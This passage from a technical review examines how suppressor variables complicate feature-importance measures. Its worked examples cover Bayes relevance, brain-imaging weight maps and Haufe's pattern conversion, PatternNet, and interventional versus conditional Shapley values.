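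Limited classifiers can also do better without a strongly relevant feature. In another of their examples, the target is 1 if X3 is 1 or if X1 and X2 are both 1, and all three features are independent fair coin flips. A classifier that can only check whether every feature on a list has a given value is most accurate, at 87.5%, when it uses X3 alone. Adding X1 or X2 to the list lowers its accuracy, although both are strongly relevant. The necessity argument therefore has to refer to the best possible classifier, as Kohavi and John's definition of relevance does.

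### Identical copies

Even for the best possible classifier, whether a feature is necessary depends on which other features are available. Suppose an engineer adds a second sensor to the Gaussian example that records exactly the same noise, so that X3 = X2. Leaving out either one alone does not reduce accuracy, because the other provides the same information. X2 has gone from strongly to weakly relevant, although neither the noise nor the original sensor has changed.

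The same happens with features that predict well by themselves. If X1 has an exact copy, the best classifier can do without either one, but its accuracy falls to 50% if it loses both. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* objects to studies that remove one feature at a time because two perfectly correlated features would both look unimportant, however well they predict.

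Necessity therefore cannot define importance, but the copies do not refute the necessity view, which claims only that necessity is sufficient for importance. The copies are a greater problem for the minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, which would give both copies of X1 zero importance. To avoid this, the researchers assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates beforehand. Near-copies remain difficult because, if X3 equals X2 plus a trace of independent noise, X2 is still strongly relevant but removing it barely affects the best prediction.

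One solution is to remove the copies together. Without X2 and X3, the best linear predictor again explains 0.221 less of the variance, but an analyst has to decide which features form a group. Another is to average over subsets, as the Shapley average does. X2 now adds 0.221 only when it comes after X1 and before X3, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Its share falls from 0.110 to 0.037, and X3 receives the same. Together the two sensors get 0.074, a third less than X2 received alone, and the difference goes to X1. Adding a redundant sensor therefore reduces the total credit for removing the noise, although the model removes as much noise as before.

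### Probabilities and decisions

Kohavi and John stated that a Bayes classifier must use every strongly relevant feature. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, corrected this with a counterexample. A feature X takes values between 0 and 1, and the class Y is +1 with probability X/2 and −1 otherwise. X is informative because the probability of +1 rises from 0 to 0.5 as X increases. But that probability never exceeds 0.5, so the best guess is always −1 and the Bayes classifier ignores X.

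The same can happen with a suppressor. Let Y be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Let X2 be 1 with probability 0.4, independently of Y. X1 is Y XOR X2, except that noise flips the result with probability 0.3. X2 has no association with Y but helps decode X1, much like the encryption key.

| Information available | Probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.914 |
| X1 = 0 | 0.885 |
| X1 and X2 differ | 0.955 |
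| X1 and X2 are equal | 0.794 |

Every probability in the table is above one half, so the best guess is always that Y is 1. That guess is right 90% of the time with or without X2, so leaving X2 out does not reduce accuracy. But it does make the probabilities much less informative. The best predictor explains 6.4% of the variance in Y with both features, but only 0.2% with X1 alone.

X2 can also affect decisions if the threshold is not one half. Suppose Y = 1 means a patient has a disease, and a doctor treats only patients whose probability of having it is at least 85%. A doctor who knows only X1 would treat everyone, but one who also knows X2 would not treat the 34% of patients for whom X1 and X2 are equal.

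Nilsson and colleagues relate the two kinds of need by assuming that every combination of feature values can occur and that the two classes are almost never equally likely. Under these assumptions, the features needed for exact probabilities are precisely the strongly relevant ones. The features needed for the best guess are also strongly relevant, but some strongly relevant features may not be needed for the best guess.

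The difference extends to other ways of scoring predictions. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that the information an optimal predictor needs depends on the loss, the rule for penalising errors. Two cases with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 of belonging to the same class call for the same guess but different forecasts. If the loss only counts wrong guesses, a predictor needs only the most probable class. Squared error requires the mean of Y given the features. Log loss, which penalises a forecast more when it gave the actual outcome less probability, requires the probability of every class.

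Removing a strongly relevant feature also may not increase squared error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues discuss an example from Ewald and colleagues in which Y is normally distributed with mean X1 and variance X2. X2 determines how uncertain a prediction is but does not change the best prediction, so removing it does not increase the squared error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the noise is independent of the features.

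They also list accuracy among the performance measures covered by their theorem, under which the drop in performance from removing a feature obeys the minimal axiom. The suppressor in the table above is a counterexample, because removing it does not reduce accuracy even though Y depends on it once X1 is known. Their proof relies on a strictly convex loss function, and accuracy does not correspond to one.

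A defender of the necessity view can accept all of this by specifying the loss. The suppressor in the last example is then important for forecasting Y but unimportant for guessing it. This concedes that "the best classifier needs it" doesn't settle whether a feature is important until someone has chosen how to score predictions.

### Importance as lost predictive power

Recent measures build the choice of loss into their definition. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* defines the predictive power of a set of features S as

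v(S) = lowest expected loss without any features − lowest expected loss with the features in S.

The importance of a feature could then be its predictive power on its own, the power lost when it is left out, or the power it adds, averaged over all subsets of the other features. In linear regression, these are the squared correlation, Darlington's usefulness and the Shapley average. The paper argues for the average because the other two ignore most of the ways in which features combine. It also distinguishes the best possible predictive power from the power of one particular model, which may not have learned to use a feature well.

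Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, chose the second option, the loss from leaving a feature out. They wanted to measure what they call intrinsic importance, because a valuable feature may look unimportant if a particular algorithm makes little use of it. For a feature or group of features S,

importance of S = V(best predictor with all features) − V(best predictor without S),

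where V is any suitable measure of performance, such as explained variance, accuracy or AUROC. The 10.1 points of accuracy in the Gaussian example are the importance of X2 on this definition. The result can never be negative, and Williamson and colleagues show how to estimate it with machine-learning models and attach a confidence interval. They leave open how large a loss has to be to matter, which they say depends on the context. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification (2026)* still uses their definition.

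Estimating this loss directly requires training a second model without the feature. A common shortcut, permutation importance, keeps the original model and shuffles the feature's values among the cases. The two estimates can differ considerably for a suppressor. In the Gaussian example, shuffling X2 lowers the optimal classifier's accuracy from 96.9% to 80.9%, below the 86.8% that the best classifier without X2 achieves. The original classifier still subtracts X2, but the shuffled values no longer match the noise in X1, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it.

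The minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues applies to both kinds of measure. It requires a score of zero for a feature that adds no information to the others, and a nonzero score for a feature that adds some.

Most of their argument concerns the first demand. They object that the Shapley average gives credit to redundant features merely because these correlate with useful ones, and they summarise the axiom as saying that variables without "exclusive information" should receive no importance. A pure suppressor does have exclusive information, so this argument does not apply to it. Only the second demand requires a measure to give the suppressor a non-zero score.

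They support the whole axiom by appealing to a consensus that importance should at least be related to predictive power. That consensus is too loose to establish the second requirement, because Pratt's shares also meet it. His shares add up to the explained variance, yet the suppressor's share is zero.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept what the second demand implies for suppressors. In an appendix, they let Y and one feature be independent fair coin flips and define the other feature as their XOR, which is the encryption example in abstract form. Permutation importance gives the coin-flip feature a positive score although that feature is independent of Y. They consider this correct because the feature still provides predictive information.

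## 2013 to 2018: classifier weights in brain imaging

How to interpret a suppressor's score became a practical question in brain imaging, where researchers were plotting such scores on images of the brain. In brain decoding, they train a classifier to tell from a recording what a person was seeing or doing, or which group the person belongs to. A linear classifier learns one weight for each channel, such as a scalp electrode or a voxel (a small cube of tissue in a scan). *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers plot these weights as maps to learn where, when and how a region contributes to a mental function.

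In *Regional Grey and White Matter Changes in Heavy Male Smokers* (2011), researchers trained a classifier to separate smokers from controls and took a positive weight at a voxel to mean that one group had more tissue there. *Clinical Utility of Machine-Learning Approaches in Schizophrenia* (2013) warns against drawing conclusions about single locations from the weights, but it also maps the regions with the largest weights as those that contributed most to telling patients from controls. These statements are compatible because a region can contribute to a classifier's decisions without differing between the groups.

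### Surgeons and brain-computer interfaces

In 2013, Haufe and colleagues objected to reading classifier weights as maps of brain function, and contrasted two uses of brain recordings. A surgeon about to remove brain tissue must know where a function is located to avoid damaging it. A brain-computer interface, which lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain activity, must decode that activity as accurately as possible, wherever it comes from. Classifiers suit the second task, but a surgeon who relied on their weights might spare tissue unrelated to the function and remove tissue the function depends on.

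The same mistake can occur with timing. A classifier can distinguish the brain's response to a stimulus from its resting activity by subtracting the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. Both periods may then get large weights, and someone who read the weights as a map of the response would conclude that the brain had responded before the stimulus appeared.

Haufe and colleagues also give a numerical example with two channels and two conditions. On channel 1, the mean reading is 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while on channel 2 it is zero in both. The noise is normally distributed, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are again proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the difference between the class means, (3, 0). The determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so the weights are

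(0.15, 0.30) × 3 / 0.063,

a ratio of 1 to 2. The channel with no information about the condition gets twice the weight of the channel that has it. Its weight is also positive, although Horst had expected suppressors to get negative ones, because here the noise on the two channels is negatively correlated.

| Channels used | Weights | Correlation with the condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | (1, 0) | 0.83 | 93.1% |
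| Channel 2 | (0, 1) | 0.04 | 50% |
| Both | (1, 2) | 0.92 | 99.0% |

The correlation of 0.04 arose by chance in the simulated sample, and the true value is zero. Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the difference between the conditions unchanged. Removing channel 2 from an interface because it contains no signal would raise the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%.

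### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues keep the classifier and convert its weights into a pattern, which says how strongly each channel varies with the classifier's output. Let x be the channel readings, measured from their means, w the weights, and s the output, which is the weighted sum of the readings. The aim is to write the readings as

x = a × s + remainder,

where a is the pattern and the remainder is uncorrelated with s. Taking the covariance of both sides with s eliminates the remainder and gives Cov(x, s) = a × Var(s). Because s is a weighted sum of the readings, Cov(x, s) is also the covariance matrix of the data, Σx, times w. The pattern is therefore

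a = Σx × w / Var(s).

In the example, Σx includes the difference between the conditions as well as the noise, so the variance of channel 1 is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. Multiplying Σx by the weights (1, 2) gives

channel 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). Channel 2's entry is zero because its weight is just large enough to make the output uncorrelated with that channel.

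For classifiers fitted by ordinary least squares, the conversion gives each channel's covariance with the target, which researchers could compute without training a classifier. The weights are the inverse of Σx times Cov(x, y), where y is the target, so multiplying them by Σx leaves Cov(x, y). Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is then no more informative than an analysis of one channel at a time. It measures marginal dependence, as the dependence view requires, and does not reflect the suppressor's contribution to accuracy.

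With other classifiers, the pattern may differ from the association with the target, because the pattern describes the classifier's own output. Suppose a poor classifier uses channel 1 alone. Its weights are (1, 0), but its pattern is (1, −0.09), because the output still contains noise that channel 2 shares. The suppressor's pattern value is therefore zero for the optimal classifier, which uses it, but non-zero for a worse classifier that ignores it. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the output makes noise channels appear in the pattern, and suggest checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

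They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal was present in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor was present in the upper left and upper right. The table shows how well several maps correlated with the true location of the signal.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
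| Weights, penalty that favours few non-zero weights | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty that favours small weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the target | 0.87 |
| Patterns from any of the three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All three classifiers put large weights in the upper right corner, which contained no signal. A significance test would not have exposed this error, because the weights were stable enough across datasets to pass it. Single-channel correlations missed part of the signal in the upper left, where the distractor obscured it, but single-channel covariances found the signal as well as the patterns did.

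In a recording from a person resting with closed eyes, Haufe and colleagues had no true pattern to compare the maps with, so they checked whether the maps were physically plausible. A single electrical source in the brain reproduced each of five patterns with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, while the best correlations for the corresponding weights were between 0.27 and 0.56.

The conversion depends on a good estimate of the covariance matrix. Kia and colleagues consider this a serious practical limitation because brain-imaging studies often have few samples and many channels. Large studies can mostly avoid the problem. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023) reports that, with 2,600 participants, converted weights from separate halves of the sample showed fair to excellent agreement.

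Researchers now use the conversion widely. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2022) applied it to scans of 1,858 children and justified it with a version of the discrete example in which the noise is head motion. The conversion also appears in AI research. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes between the weights that best read a concept from a model's internal activity and the pattern along which that activity moves when the concept changes.

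*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) recommends the simpler remedy of interpreting only a model's accuracy and ignoring its weights. Researchers can still locate information by training a separate classifier on each small neighbourhood of the brain. In the two-channel example, though, an accuracy of 99.0% would show that the two channels together contain information about the condition, but not that only channel 1 contains any by itself.

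### Inferring causes from dependence

The surgeon's question is causal, since it concerns what would happen to a function if someone removed the tissue, but a pattern contains only associations. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) works out which causal conclusions such associations allow. It compares encoding models, which predict each brain measurement from the experimental condition and so test marginal dependence, with decoding models, which predict the condition from all the measurements and so can test conditional dependence.

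The conclusion either test supports depends on whether the condition comes before or after the brain activity. If an experimenter chooses a stimulus at random, brain activity cannot have caused that choice, so any brain measurement associated with the stimulus must be an effect of it. Conditional dependence is less informative, as shown by two causal diagrams in which S is the stimulus and X1 and X2 are brain measurements.

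- S → X1 ← X2
- S → X1 → X2

In the first diagram, X2 is a suppressor that a decoder needs, although the stimulus, S, does not affect it. In the second, S does affect X2, but a decoder does not need it once X1 is known.

The situation is harder when the condition is a response, such as a movement, that follows the brain activity. An association between a region and the response may then arise because the region causes the response or because something else causes both. Testing both kinds of dependence narrows down the possibilities in either setting:

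| Marginal dependence | Conditional dependence | Randomised stimulus | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| Yes | No | Only an indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

"Direct" here means direct relative to the other measurements in the analysis. Researchers cannot use an encoding model alone to separate direct from indirect effects, or a decoding model alone to determine whether a measurement is an effect.

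Pure suppressors are in the third row. Other researchers had called them confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues preferred to say that these features provide "brain state context", because they don't invalidate the interpretation of other features and can be informative themselves. For instance, if no unmeasured variable influences both X1 and X2, the first diagram's combination of dependences implies that X2 causes X1. Earlier researchers had used this reasoning to argue that fast brain waves called gamma oscillations influence a slower rhythm in the sensorimotor cortex. A measure that gave every suppressor zero importance would discard this evidence.

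Under these rules, a surgeon can use a pattern to identify regions that a function does not depend on, but a non-zero value does not prove that the function depends on a region. Even ruling a region out requires assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because influences happen to cancel exactly. The lamp with two switches violates this assumption because each switch affects the lamp but, considered alone, is statistically independent of it. Weichwald and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in nature. Near-cancellation could still make a real cause hard to detect in limited data.

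They applied the rules to brain recordings from 17 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan an arm movement. All six brain signals they analysed were associated with the instruction, so none was a pure suppressor. Only two, from sensorimotor and visual areas, still helped to decode the instruction once the other five were known. They concluded that the instruction affected the other four only indirectly. This conclusion treats a failure to detect conditional dependence as evidence that there was none, and for one of the four signals the p-value was 0.126, close to their cut-off of 0.10.

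Weichwald and colleagues found another use for the conversion from weights to patterns. It turns a linear decoding model into an encoding model, so researchers who start with a decoding model can apply the joint rules. They must assume that all variables are jointly normal, because linear models detect only correlation, and uncorrelated variables can still be dependent if they are not jointly normal.

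### Real recordings with added signals

None of this shows how often suppressors distort maps of real data. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argued that the examples given by Haufe and colleagues were special cases with weak signals. They used five minutes of recordings from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient, who was resting with closed eyes, and kept 38 channels after excluding faulty or noisy electrodes. They randomly labelled short stretches of the recording as condition A or B, which gave 60 and 56 usable trials. They then added an artificial signal to the A trials on some channels, so they knew which channels contained the signal and the noise was still real.

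They varied the signal's strength relative to the noise from 1 to 8, and the number of channels containing it from 2 to all 38. At each setting, they trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and a second classifier designed to use few channels. They ranked the channels by the size of their weights and counted high-ranking channels with no added signal as false positives. For comparison, they tested each channel separately for a difference between A and B.

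Both classifiers produced false positives only when the signal was weak, and these rarely ranked among the top ten channels. The classifier that favoured few channels produced fewer false positives. In 60% of the settings, the single-channel tests found every channel with a signal, but they missed many when the signal was weak. At signal strengths above 4, they also flagged channels without a signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that weights are sometimes a reliable guide to where the signal is, and that some researchers are wrong to treat single-channel tests as an infallible standard.

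Strong signals do not eliminate false positives for optimal linear classifiers in general. Doubling the signal in the two-channel example leaves the best weights at 1 to 2, because their ratio depends on the noise and not on the size of the difference between the conditions. But the suppressor becomes much less necessary, since channel 1 alone is then right 99.9% of the time. A support vector machine can find a wide gap between such clearly separated classes without cancelling much noise, which probably explains why the false positives disappeared.

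A false positive in the separate channel tests is also a chance difference that would tend to vanish in new data, whereas a suppressor's weight would remain in new data with the same noise, because the best classifier would be less accurate without it.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda state several limitations. They had to make many arbitrary choices and did not vary how the noise was correlated between channels, which determines a suppressor's weight. Scans such as functional MRI are likely to have smoother signals than implanted electrodes, so the results may not apply to them. The results are also hard to use in practice because a researcher with real data does not know how strong or widespread the signal is, and so cannot easily tell whether the weights are trustworthy.

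### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Suppressors also affect methods for explaining neural networks. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that such methods should at least work on a linear model, the simplest network. Their test case has the same structure as the discrete example, with a distractor as the noise and best weights of (1, −1). If the second input recorded the distractor at twice the size, the best weights would be (1, −0.5), even though the signal had not changed. The direction of the weights therefore depends largely on the distractor.

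The popular methods of the time failed this test. Some, such as saliency maps, show how the output responds to small changes in each input. For a linear model, these responses are the weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead multiplies each weight by its input. When the target and the distractor are both 1, the inputs are 2 and 1, and LRP assigns them contributions of 2 and −1. These add up to the correct output of 1, but the distractor accounts for half of the first contribution and all of the second.

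Kindermans and colleagues first estimate the signal, the part of the input that varies with the output, by multiplying the pattern by the output. In the example, the pattern is (1, 0) and the output is 1, so the signal is (1, 0). Multiplying the signal by the weights gives a contribution of 1 for the first input and 0 for the suppressor, and these still add up to the output.

A deep network needs a pattern for every neuron. To test an estimate of a neuron's signal, Kindermans and colleagues subtract it from the neuron's input and check how well a linear model can still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. The estimate is good if the model predicts poorly. For a linear neuron, this criterion gives the same formula that Haufe and colleagues derived. But many networks use neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a neuron has to cancel distractors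 only when its output is positive, so Kindermans and colleagues calculate one pattern for positive outputs and another for negative ones.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both work backwards through the network from its output. PatternNet replaces the weights with the positive patterns and produces an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by its pattern value and produces a heat map of contributions.

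"Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution" tested the approach on VGG-16, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. In its higher layers, the weights were hardly better than random directions at capturing a neuron's signal, while the learned patterns captured much more of it. This suggests that much of a neuron's weight in real networks also serves to cancel distractors.

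A second experiment tested faithfulness, meaning whether the model's output changes when features rated important are removed. The researchers replaced small patches of each image with their average colour, starting with those rated most important, and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its original answer. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with PatternAttribution using separate positive and negative patterns. The single linear pattern, the direct extension of the brain-imaging formula, did worse than the older approaches and beat only a random order.

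This test shows which patches the network responds to, but not whether those patches are associated with the target. The photographs contained no known suppressors, though later benchmarks did include them. The exact result for linear models also doesn't guarantee that a suppressor gets a score of zero in a deep network, because each pattern relates a neuron's inputs to that neuron's output, not to the target.

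In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found another weakness in PatternAttribution, LRP and several similar methods. Their explanations did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Those layers help determine the final answer, so the way they do this could change without changing the heat map.

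## 2017 to 2020: Shapley values and the choice between model and data

PatternAttribution works only on neural networks. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a method and software package that uses Shapley values to explain single predictions of any model. The players are again the features, but instead of the explained variance, SHAP divides among them the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a driver will crash. The scores add up to the difference between that driver's predicted probability and the average for everyone with a licence.

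SHAP uses the same formula as the Shapley average in regression, but replaces R²(S) with v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. In regression, an analyst can fit a new model for each set of predictors, whereas SHAP explains a single trained model. That model needs a value for every input, so SHAP requires a rule for filling in the unknown features.

### Two rules for unknown features

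Researchers fill in many possible values and average the model's outputs. They disagree about where the values should come from.

- Interventional rule: draw the unknown features from their overall distribution, whatever the known features are.
- Conditional rule: draw the unknown features from their distribution among cases that share the known values.

If f is the model, x_S the known values and X_R the remaining features, the two versions of v are

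interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

In the discrete example, the optimal model computes X1 − X2. Suppose X1 is 2 and X2 is unknown. Under the interventional rule, X2 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the output is 1 or 3 and the average is 2. Under the conditional rule, X2 must be +1 because X1 is never 2 otherwise, so the output is 1. The two rules agree when the features are independent.

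Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional rule. But the distribution of unknown features given known ones is hard to estimate, so their software used the interventional rule as an approximation. Other researchers then disagreed about whether to improve the approximation or change the definition.

### The case for the interventional rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the software was right and the definition was wrong. In their main example, two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs X1. When both are 1, under the conditional rule, learning X2 first reveals X1 and raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while learning X2 second adds nothing. X2 therefore gets a score of 0.25 even though the model never uses it, whereas under the interventional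 rule it gets zero.

Their general argument is causal and separates an object's real properties from the numbers someone enters into the model. Age may be related to blood pressure in patients, but a user can type in a different age and leave the blood pressure entry unchanged. Setting some inputs this way leaves the others with their usual distribution, which is the interventional rule. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes what among patients, because the inputs cause the model's output.

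Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds an objection to the conditional rule. With two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores from two causal models, one where X1 influences X2 and one where X2 influences X1. If a common cause produces the correlation, as in the Gaussian example, both models are false.

### The case for the conditional rule

Aas and colleagues wanted to improve the approximation. They take v(S) to be the best estimate of the model's output given only the features in S. Under squared error, this estimate is the conditional average. Features in real data are rarely independent, and Aas and colleagues warn that treating them as independent "may give very wrong explanations".

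They also show how much the choice can matter. They trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation. For one customer, the original SHAP method showed one group lowering the predicted risk more than any other, while their conditional method showed the same group raising it more than any other.

In 2019, Frye and colleagues argued that the interventional rule feeds impossible cases to the model. Rozenfeld gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. A model has no training data for such cases, so its output may be arbitrary. In the discrete example, the interventional rule includes the impossible pair X1 = 2 and X2 = −1, for which the model outputs 3, although the target is always −1 or +1. Rozenfeld still prefers the interventional rule and considers this a practical problem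 that better data or models can reduce.

Each side measured error against its own definition of the true score, so the experiments did not settle the matter. Aas and colleagues simulated data with three and ten features and calculated the true scores with the conditional rule. In one ten-feature experiment, their best method reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the true score as a feature's weight times its distance from its mean. That is the interventional score for any linear model, so the conditional scores were bound to look worse.

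### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that neither rule is best in general. Interventional scores are true to the model, because only features the model uses can receive credit, while conditional scores are true to the data, because they reflect correlations among the features. They illustrated the difference with health records from 25,535 people, using a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its interventional score was zero, but it received conditional credit because it was correlated with the other features. Conditional scores can therefore help find bias, since a model may rely indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

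Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the model with a bank that refuses loans. Applicants want to know what to change to get a loan under this particular model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced the values of up to ten features with the average, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

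That result follows from the formula because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly its interventional score. No other ranking can therefore reduce the log odds faster. The test confirms that interventional scores suit this purpose, provided applicants can change one feature without changing others.

Chen and colleagues take their example of being true to the data from biology, where researchers care more about genes than about any particular model. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that gives many features a weight of zero. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 causal genes than ranking them by interventional scores, and both did better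 than a random order. A lasso tends to give weight to only a few genes in a correlated group, and the conditional rule gives the others some credit.

Switching the model to an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, gave similar results with interventional scores. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. The biological example therefore supports spreading credit among correlated genes, but not necessarily the conditional rule.

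Researchers still disagree about which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional rule the most common. Gnasso (2026) writes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that the choice "is not a settled matter" and that the two rules estimate different quantities.

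*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a similar position. It links the interventional rule to how a prediction would change if someone forced a feature to a reference value, and the conditional rule to how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature. For tabular data, it recommends reporting interventional scores by default and discussing conditional ones when features have a meaningful structural relationship, such as one column being a function of another. Its reporting checklist includes the choice of rule.

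### The suppressor gets credit under both rules

The arguments on both sides mostly concern features that a model does not use but that correlate with ones it does use. A suppressor is different because the optimal model uses it. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores for the Gaussian example and found that the suppressor receives credit under either rule.

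Consider a case with X1 = 0.5 and X2 = −0.6. The optimal weights are 0.703 and −0.711, so the model's output is

0.703 × 0.5 + 0.711 × 0.6 = 0.778.

The average output over all cases is zero, so the two scores must add up to 0.778. The table shows v for each set of known features.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 0.351 | 0.376 |
| X2 | 0.427 | 0 |
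| X1 and X2 | 0.778 | 0.778 |

Under the interventional rule, an unknown feature contributes its average, which is zero. X1 therefore adds 0.351 and X2 adds 0.427 regardless of which becomes known first, and these amounts are their scores. X2, the suppressor, gets more credit than X1, the only feature associated with the target.

Under the conditional rule, the order matters. If X2 becomes known first, its value of −0.6 implies an expected X1 of about −0.607. The two contributions to the output cancel, so v stays at zero. If X1 is already known, the expected X2 is only about −0.035. Learning that X2 is really −0.6 shows that noise has probably lowered X1, and the output rises from 0.376 to 0.778. The scores are

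X1: ½ × (0.376 + 0.778) = 0.577

X2: ½ × (0 + 0.402) = 0.201.

X2 gets all of its conditional credit from the ordering where it comes after X1. Its whole share of the explained variance in regression came from the same ordering.

X1 usually outscores the suppressor, X2. Over all cases, the interventional scores have a standard deviation of 0.94 for X1 and 0.50 for X2, the same as the weights on standardized features. The conditional scores have standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.20. Gnasso uses the conditional rule to divide the variance of a model's output among the features, and on that measure X2 gets about 13%.

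The conditional rule gives the suppressor less credit on average than the interventional rule, but it can give more in a single case. If X1 is 2 and X2 is 0, the interventional score of X2 is zero because X2 is at its mean. Its conditional score is 0.228, because X2 averages about 0.64 when X1 is 2, and a value of zero suggests that less of X1 is noise.

The sign of a score can also mislead. Low values of X2 are equally common in both classes, but in the worked prediction X2 = −0.6 has a positive score under both rules, which might suggest that low values are typical of the class +1. In the diabetes example, Martin and Haufe found that high carbohydrate intake received negative Shapley values, as if eating more carbohydrates lowered the risk of the disease. They propose causal context Shapley values as a correction.

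On the necessity view, X2 should get some credit, and the two rules differ only over how much. Both rules are wrong to give it any in this model if the dependence view is right. A score that is "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense has the same problem, because the phrase refers to correlations among features, not to association with the target. Neither formula for v includes the target, so an analyst can calculate both kinds of score from the model and unlabelled cases.

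A method can use the Shapley formula without crediting suppressors. Wilming and colleagues also analysed a version in which v(S) is the sum, over the features in S, of each feature's weight in the full model times its correlation with the target. Each feature then contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so its Shapley value is that product, as in Pratt's measure, and X2 again gets zero.

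## 2021 to 2023: the proposal that an important feature must depend on the target

Both Shapley rules give the suppressor credit, and neither formula includes the target. Between 2021 and 2022, Rick Wilming, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a definition under which a feature counts as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target, regardless of how a model uses the feature.

They were responding to the lack of an agreed standard for correct explanations. LIME, a popular method from 2016, explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for similar cases. Its designers, Ribeiro and colleagues, did not define which features it should highlight. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues consider this circular, because the algorithm then defines the importance it is supposed to measure. They make this argument in *Explainable AI needs formal notions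 of explanation correctness* (2024), an early version of their 2026 paper.

### The argument from misreading

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. LIME presents sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor uses this to decide whether to trust the diagnosis. The doctor can do so only if the highlighted symptoms are related to flu. Wilming, Haufe and their colleagues similarly pointed out that when a method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, researchers will typically discuss that region as a correlate or even a cause of it.

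Readers usually infer from a feature's high importance score that the feature is related to the target, but a suppressor can get a high score without being related to it. The proposed remedy was to make this inference valid by definition, so that a method may call a feature important only if it is related to the target.

Haufe and colleagues later described several tasks that rely on this inference. A radiologist may trust a model's cancer diagnosis after learning that the model relied on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. Someone checking a dataset for confounders must recognise which features are associated with the target before asking where the association comes from.

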